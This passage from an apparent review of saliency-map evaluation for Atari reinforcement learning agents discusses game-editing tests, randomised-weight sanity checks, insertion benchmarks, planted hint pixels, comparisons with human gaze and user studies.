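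Atrey and colleagues conclude that brightness does not determine behaviour. But the agent played worse when the score changed, so the highlight had correctly picked out something that mattered. The map did not show how much each change would hurt performance. The edits also don't prove that the agent navigated by the score, since a score that counts down from 3,000 is unfamiliar and could have disrupted the network in other ways.

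The third hypothesis was that enemies become brighter on the maps as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid nearby ones. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies was somewhat brighter when it was near (a correlation of −0.28 between distance and brightness), while another was slightly brighter when it was far away (0.12). When the team moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant. The hypothesis came from watching videos of the maps, so plotting distance against brightness would have cast doubt on it even without editing the game.

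Game editing is the most direct test available because the agent still sees frames that the game could draw. It requires a simulator with an adjustable state, and someone has to think of the right edit. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated edits would not work well for recurrent agents, which retain information from before each edit.

### Maps from networks with random weights

A more basic test is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared some saliency methods to edge detectors, which can outline the objects in a photograph without any training, and proposed two checks. The first replaces the learned weights with random ones and compares the maps from before and after. The second trains a network on randomly assigned labels, from which it can learn nothing useful about the images, and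 checks whether the maps still seem sensible. They found that some popular methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the data.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the first check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing it is weak evidence. A method that used the weights only to generate random noise would also pass, because new weights would give new noise.

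Reviewers disagree about which methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two full passes among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, while Sarpong and Commey, citing the same work, list six methods that pass the check with random weights. One reason is that numerical similarity measures did not always match what people saw. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the outline of a bird stayed visible in maps of the gradient times the input no matter how many layers were randomized.

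Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network's weights. In a game with a black background, even random gradients would therefore produce a map in which only the objects have scores. If a map shows the ball and paddle clearly, that clarity may come from the frame rather than the agent.

Huber and colleagues applied the first check to perturbation methods, using deep Q-networks for the Atari games Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. They computed maps for 1,000 states of each game. They randomised one layer after another, starting with the output layer, and compared the maps by rank correlation, structural similarity and the similarity of their edges. The methods included RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the frame and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the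 output is high. The table combines their results with those that Sarpong and Commey list for image classifiers.

| Method | Result with random weights | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pass | Classifiers |
| Integrated gradients | Pass | Classifiers |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | Pass | Classifiers |
| Grad-CAM | Partial or dependent on the variant | Classifiers |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Classifiers |
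| Occlusion, RISE, SARFA | Pass | Atari agents |
| LIME | Pass on two of three similarity measures | Atari agents |
| Blur score of Greydanus and colleagues | Little dependence on the output layer | Atari agents |

LIME's one poor result is probably harmless, because LIME divides a frame into the same patches no matter how the network changes, and the borders between patches make the edges in the maps look alike. Guided backpropagation is more concerning because Rosynski and colleagues preferred it for agents and Bertoin and colleagues used it to make training masks. Sarpong and Commey caution that results vary with the implementation, architecture and dataset, so the classifier results may not hold for agents.

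Starting at the output layer also has a drawback. When only that layer is randomised, the convolutional filters still respond to the ball, and a random mixture of their responses also depends on it, so a correct map of the altered network could resemble the original map. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes that critics have found important shortcomings in such top-down checks, and uses one only as a complementary diagnostic, on an image classifier. This objection weakens the criticism of the blur score less than it weakens most others, because scoring only the chosen action, with the same network and blur, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

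### Uncovering pixels in order of importance

Deletion tests remove the highest-ranked pixels first and record how fast the output falls. Insertion tests start from a fully masked frame and restore the highest-ranked pixels first. If the ranking is faithful, the output should rise quickly, so the area under the curve of output against pixels restored should be large.

Huber and colleagues chose insertion because deletion resembles how perturbation methods create their maps. They restored 84 pixels at a time, which takes 84 steps for a full frame, and recorded both the Q-value and the advantage of the action under study. They masked frames with black in one version of the test and with random noise in another. The table shows which method had the highest average score over 1,000 states.

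| Output and mask | Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | Occlusion | LIME | Occlusion | LIME |
| Advantage, black | SARFA | LIME | SARFA | SARFA |
| Q-value, noise | RISE | LIME | RISE | RISE |
| Advantage, noise | RISE | RISE | Random map | Random map |

In the two cells marked "Random map", a random ranking of pixels narrowly beat every method. The preprint's incorrect formula for SARFA was probably a misprint, because the 2022 journal version of the benchmark gives the standard formula and reports the same scores.

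The team also changed how occlusion and SARFA alter the frame, which reversed many of the results. These are the scores for Pac-Man.

| Map | Q-value, black mask | Q-value, noise mask | Advantage, black mask | Advantage, noise mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
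| SARFA with blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

An occlusion map made by measuring the agent's response to black patches is nearly six times as good as a random map when the test also masks with black, but worse than a random map when the test uses noise. Maps made with grey patches have the opposite pattern, probably because noise that varies evenly between black and white averages to grey. A high score therefore partly shows that the map and the test alter the frame in the same way.

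The distinction between Q-value and advantage is more stable. For Pac-Man, occlusion had the highest Q-value scores and SARFA the highest advantage scores under both masks, provided that the map altered the frame in a way that suited the mask. Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action and occlusion or RISE for explaining the value of a state. This agrees with the argument in the section on target outputs that action choice and state value need separate explanations.

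Computing time also influenced the ranking. The team tried 4,918 combinations of settings but chose only from those that took three seconds or less per map. For SARFA, circles with a radius of 1 pixel scored 7.03 on the measure used for tuning but took 12 seconds, so the team used a radius of 2, which scored 1.46. A researcher who needs only a few maps could wait longer and might get a different ranking.

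### Unfamiliar frames and the proposed remedies

The results depend so heavily on the mask because masked frames, like the half-faded frames used by integrated gradients, are unlike anything the agent saw in training. Halfway through an insertion test, an Atari agent may see half a paddle, a few bricks and part of the score on an otherwise black screen. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a fully masked frame a higher value than the original. Restoring the pixels then lowers the output on average, so a faithful map could score poorly.

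Blurring is meant to reduce this problem by removing detail without adding a block of colour, but in the benchmark the maps still depended on the mask. Blurred versions of SARFA did best when tested with noise masks and poorly with black ones, much like versions that used grey patches. Using several kinds of mask shows when a result depends on one of them, but not which mask gives the right answer.

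A more thorough remedy is to retrain the network on altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applied this remove-and-retrain test, proposed by Hooker and colleagues, to image classifiers. It removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what was left. Their accuracy fell steeply as more pixels were removed, so the removed pixels had contained information useful for the task.

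Retraining with the highlighted features masked is a much less suitable test for agents. The new network may learn to use other features, so its performance shows which information the task requires, not which information the original agent used. If a coin and a wall both mark the end of a level, an agent trained without the coin could rely on the wall and do just as well. Masking can also fail to remove the information, because a grey patch the size of the ball still shows where the ball is. The test would also require a lot of computation, since making a new blur map for each of 40 million training frames, at about 256 forward passes per map, would add about 10 billion passes.

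Editing the game avoids both the unfamiliar pictures and the retraining, but it can still create a state the agent has never reached. Moving the tunnel in Breakout may have done this.

### Planted hint pixels

In all the tests described so far, nobody knows in advance what the agent uses. Greydanus and colleagues addressed this by adding a known shortcut to the input. For each of three games, they took an expert agent and added a row of hint pixels to the top of every frame, with one lit pixel marking the expert's most probable action. New agents then learned to predict the expert's choices from these frames. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels were random.

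After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell by watching them play which ones had learned the shortcut. The blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because the hint pixels were bright for the agents that had learned it.

They then surveyed 31 university students. Each student watched videos of an overfitted agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

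| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfitted agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18 out of 31, and about two thirds of the students identified the hint pixels as the overfitted agent's main source of information. But 13 students still failed to pick the control agent, even though the fault was in a part of the screen that has no role in the game. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the same agents twice.

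This experiment is good evidence that a blur map can reveal a strong shortcut in a separate part of the screen. Real shortcuts are often harder to see because they involve objects that a good player would also use. For example, a Pong agent's maps may highlight the paddle whether the agent follows a memorised sequence or positions its paddle sensibly. The agents also learned by imitation and not from rewards, which made the shortcut easy to plant but leaves open whether the method would work as well on faults that arise through trial and error.

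A stricter version of the test would include pairs in which neither agent is faulty, to measure how often the maps lead people to suspect a sound agent. Giving the overfitted agents false hints would also show how much they relied on those hints.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared blur maps of PPO agents with human gaze in six Atari games. The gaze data came from expert players who could take their time over each frame. Because agents reach states that good players avoid, the team trained a network on the gaze data to predict where a person would look in any frame. They then compared its predictions with the agents' maps on 100 frames per game.

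The average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted human gaze was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterwards. During training, similarity to human gaze rose with the game score, and the two had an average correlation of 0.81. The maps of agents trained from different random starting points were also very consistent, with a correlation of 0.92.

A correlation of 0.32 means that human gaze accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the agents' maps. More than half of that correlation was present in untrained networks, apparently because random filters respond to conspicuous objects. Rosynski and colleagues claim that early highlights on fish and submarines reveal learning, but they did not compare them with highlights from untrained networks. The correlation with the game score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise during training will be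 correlated, and many do.

The discount factor changed what the maps highlighted. In Breakout, the maps were brightest at the ball for agents with a discount factor of 0.9 and at the number of remaining lives for agents with 0.9999. In Seaquest, agents with 0.9 scored 15% higher than those with 0.99. The maps for the 0.99 agents were brighter at the oxygen bar and less focused on approaching enemies. These changes make sense because a larger discount factor gives more weight to distant rewards. They are better evidence that the maps reflect learning than the maps' resemblance to human gaze is.

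Guo and colleagues also compared the maps with human gaze to diagnose the agents' mistakes, using 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps in these frames were less like human gaze than usual, and the team concluded that the agent had failed to notice important objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, they were more like human gaze, and the team concluded that the agent had noticed the ghost but chosen the wrong move. The second conclusion is doubtful because the player's figure and the ghost occupy the same small area as the ghost closes in, so any map that highlights either one will resemble human gaze more closely.

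Human gaze cannot serve as ground truth for an agent's attribution maps. A person can remember the number of lives without looking at it, while an agent without memory has to read it from every frame. A correct map would therefore highlight the life counter even when the person doesn't look there, and would match human gaze less well than an incorrect map that covered only the ball. Guo and colleagues left out gradient methods because the maps these methods produce often highlight regions without relevant objects. They thereby assumed that such regions don't influence the agent.

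### Whether maps help people understand an agent

A faithful saliency map may still be of little use to its reader. In 2021, Huber, Weitz, André and Amir ran a user study that combined saliency maps with strategy summaries, which are short selections of an agent's behaviour in important states. They made the maps with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation and measured participants' understanding of the agents, trust and satisfaction. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the study showed that saliency maps were lacking as explanations of single actions. That paper therefore replaced the maps with reward decomposition, in which the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and combined this with summaries.

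Huber and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in their benchmark. They accept that maps alone may not be a suitable final explanation for users, and argue that checking faithfulness is even more important when maps are an integral part of a larger explanation system.

In the 2025 conference paper *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues called saliency maps inadequate for safety-critical agents. Their nine-condition user study found that overviews of a whole policy helped people more than explanations of single actions did. But the single-action explanations were estimates of future reward and risk, not heatmaps, so the study gives only indirect evidence against saliency maps.

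These results are consistent with the hint-pixel survey, where students had to spot one conspicuous difference between two agents. That is much easier than forming a general picture of how an agent plays.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the maps can suggest what to test. Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend using maps as an exploratory tool. Guo and colleagues propose looking first at frames where the agent's map differs most from human gaze, then editing the game to test the ideas those frames suggest.

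This approach has worked in some cases. Hilton and colleagues used their buzzsaw maps to predict correctly how the edited CoinRun agent would fail. Beylier and colleagues confirmed the importance of Breakout's bricks by recolouring them. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the maps of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent did not highlight the ghosts, which led them to check the rewards. They found that the agent received zero for being caught, so it had no direct penalty to learn from. They did not test this explanation by adding a penalty and retraining the agent.

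The reply depends on whether maps suggest better hypotheses than watching the agent does. The hint pixels are the clearest evidence in its favour, since the researchers could not identify the overfitted agents from their play alone. The Amidar enemies are evidence against it, because the maps suggested a pattern that did not exist. Published successes are also weak evidence of the overall rate, as researchers are more likely to report maps that proved useful. Researchers could test whether maps help by giving one group videos with maps and another group the same videos without them, asking both for predictions about edited games, and comparing how many are right.

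### Recent evaluations

The available rankings include no results for Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT on reinforcement learning agents. Huber and colleagues tested only perturbation methods on agents, and the results for the other three methods in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 table come from classifiers. In those results, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better than Grad-CAM in the check with random weights, but this does not establish that they explain an agent's actions more accurately.

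In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software so that researchers could check attributions against a known mechanism. The software reproduces the console's memory and pictures exactly in 64 games and also supplies approximate gradients. In one demonstration, they used gradients to measure how pushing the joystick right affects the screen in Space Invaders. The ordinary gradient was zero everywhere, even though the joystick moves the cannon, because the cannon's position is a whole number of pixels and has no derivative. When they smoothed the position, the entire gradient fell on the cannon.

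Gradients normally stop at the environment. Such an emulator might help, since it could pass an approximate gradient from the screen back to the agent's action. However, Maier and colleagues state that it is not yet a benchmark for explanation methods, and they neither rank methods nor study a trained agent. Also, only the console's mechanism is known, so a network that learned to play on it would be as hard to check as before.

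Researchers would need a network built to follow a given rule, such as the paddle agent's preference of $2(b-p)$, to have a known answer about the agent itself. Even then, the correct scores for a move depend on the baseline, so they would have to specify the target output and the baseline before they could judge any method wrong.
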